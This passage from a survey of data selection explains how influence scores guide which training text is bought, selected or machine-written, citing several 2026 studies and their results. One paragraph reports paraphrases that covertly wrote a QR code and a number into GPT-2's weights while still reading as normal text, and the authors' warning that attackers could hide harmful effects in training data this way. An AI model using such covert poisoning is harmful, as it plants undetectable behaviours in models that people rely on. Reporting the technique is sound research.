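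Some of the reversed method's lead over LESS may come from its use of random examples. LESS used only its highest-scoring examples, whereas the main results for the reversed method came from sets that were half high-scoring and half random. In three of the five instruction-tuning set-ups, these mixed sets did better than sets of only high-scoring examples. The random half adds variety and keeps the final set closer to the random set assumed in computing the scores.

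Jain and colleagues also didn't compare their method with training directly on the 1,024 target examples. A developer with so little target text would probably want to train on it too, although it could then no longer serve as a separate test.

### Buying text

Axelrod designed cynical selection partly to choose which sentences to pay human translators for. The pool is the client's untranslated text, and the seed is the text already translated. Each translation costs money, so it's worth updating the scores after every pick instead of selecting in batches.

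The score's length penalty measures how extra words affect the model's probabilities, but the score doesn't include the translator's fee. A developer with a fixed budget could divide each sentence's expected reduction in loss by its cost and buy the sentence with the highest ratio, recalculating after each purchase.

Translation is unusually easy because the developer can read the source text before paying. A publisher may not want to hand over a book for scoring. Axelrod points out that a client with confidential target text can share its word statistics instead of the text itself, and a seller could presumably do the same. Word counts are enough for a unigram score, but a neural score requires someone to run the model on the full text.

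### Writing text to raise a score

A developer can also train a language model to write text that scores well. *Learning To Simulate* (2018) describes an early, similar method, in which a program adjusted the settings of a data simulator. The program trained a model on the simulator's output and used the model's accuracy on validation data as the reward for the settings. Each reward required training a model on a whole new dataset.

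In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) instead gave each generated text its own reward. Their generator, a version of Llama 3.2, paraphrased Wikipedia articles. They trained a second model on the paraphrases and differentiated through that training, as MAGIC does, to estimate how much each paraphrase had improved a chosen measure. Reinforcement learning then made the generator more likely to write text like the paraphrases that earned high rewards.

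In one test, the measure was the second model's loss on German text. The articles were in English and the instructions didn't mention German, but the generator learned to write its paraphrases in German. It did the same in Spanish, French and Italian when those were the target languages. Simpler rewards, such as similarity to the target text, produced the right language only in rare cases where the generator kept repeating a few words. This is evidence that influence scores can guide how training text is written as well as which text is selected, though the second model took only one training step on each batch.

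The method also works for goals with no practical use. Thrush and colleagues used it to write paraphrases that changed part of GPT-2's weights into a scannable QR code. In a similar test, the paraphrases that put the number 67 into the weights still looked like normal Wikipedia text. A high score shows that a text changes the chosen measure, but reading the text may not reveal how. Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use the same method to hide harmful effects in training data.

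Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tried score-guided writing in pretraining. They gave each model only a tenth of the text that would normally suit its size. When repeating that text stopped helping, a generator rewrote it as paraphrases or in new formats such as questions and answers. Yu and Xiong rewarded the generator for good writing, faithfulness to the source, and estimated influence, computed with the same reversal that Jain and colleagues use. They updated the generator each time the main model stopped improving.

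The results for a model with 400 million weights were:

| Training text | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 46.8% |
| With rewriting, no quality reward | 47.9% |
| With rewriting, no faithfulness reward | 48.5% |
| With rewriting, no influence reward | 49.1% |
| With rewriting, all three rewards | 50.3% |
| New original text instead of rewriting | 51.2% |

The influence reward added 1.2 points, but each of the other two rewards added more. The faithfulness reward raised the share of reformatted texts that were faithful to their sources from 55 to 96 percent. Many of the unfaithful texts without it had answers that were wrong or that the source didn't support. A developer who uses influence scores to guide writing therefore needs a separate check for accuracy.

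Models with 1.1 and 2 billion weights did slightly better, by 0.2 and 0.8 points, when trained with rewritten text than when trained on the same amount of new original text. Some of this gain may come from the question-and-answer format, which resembles the tests. But at 1.1 billion weights, rewriting also gave a lower loss on held-out web text than repetition did (2.771 nats versus 2.855), so format doesn't explain the whole benefit.

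For the same number of training tokens, rewriting used 5 times as many processor hours as repetition for the smallest model and 2.6 times as many at 1.1 billion weights. Using MATES to choose which of the original texts to repeat took much less compute than rewriting, but it raised the smallest model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, presumably because the model had already learned most of what it could from them.

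*Optimsyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used influence scores to improve the instructions given to a generator. One model wrote instructions for each source document, and a much larger model followed them to write a question and answer. The first model's reward was the estimated influence of that pair on a third model, Qwen3-8B. After fine-tuning on the resulting data, Qwen3-8B scored 57.0 percent on a set of history questions, compared with 52.8 percent for the best of nine existing datasets.

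The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the influence score, because the datasets also came from different sources and generators. In the medical trial, Fan and colleagues scored text against the test questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, so their MedQA accuracy of 58.8 percent can't serve as a final test. That accuracy also only matched the accuracy from the best existing dataset.

### Where candidates come from

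A scoring rule can rank only the text in the pool. Axelrod's program reveals one kind of gap by marking a word as "impossible" if it appears in the target text but in none of the candidates. A developer who sees "leek" marked this way knows to look for recipes with leeks, but not where to find good ones. Influence methods are less helpful for finding gaps because they represent the desired change as a long list of weight adjustments, which doesn't name a missing subject.

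Generators can fill some gaps without anyone identifying them, as the German test shows, but Llama 3.2 could already write German. Rewriting a corpus can make its facts easier to learn, but it can't reliably supply facts that neither the corpus nor the generator contains. People have to collect those, for example by interviewing speakers of a little-written language or getting permission to use a hospital's records. Fan and colleagues describe the obstacles in fields such as medicine and law, where experts are expensive, privacy rules are strict, and labels are hard to keep consistent.

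A developer can reduce the risk of an expensive purchase by collecting a small sample and measuring how much it improves the model. The sample will often overstate the value of the rest, because the first few texts on a subject missing from the training data usually improve the model more than later ones. It can also understate that value when a skill takes many examples to learn, since a small sample may then show no benefit.
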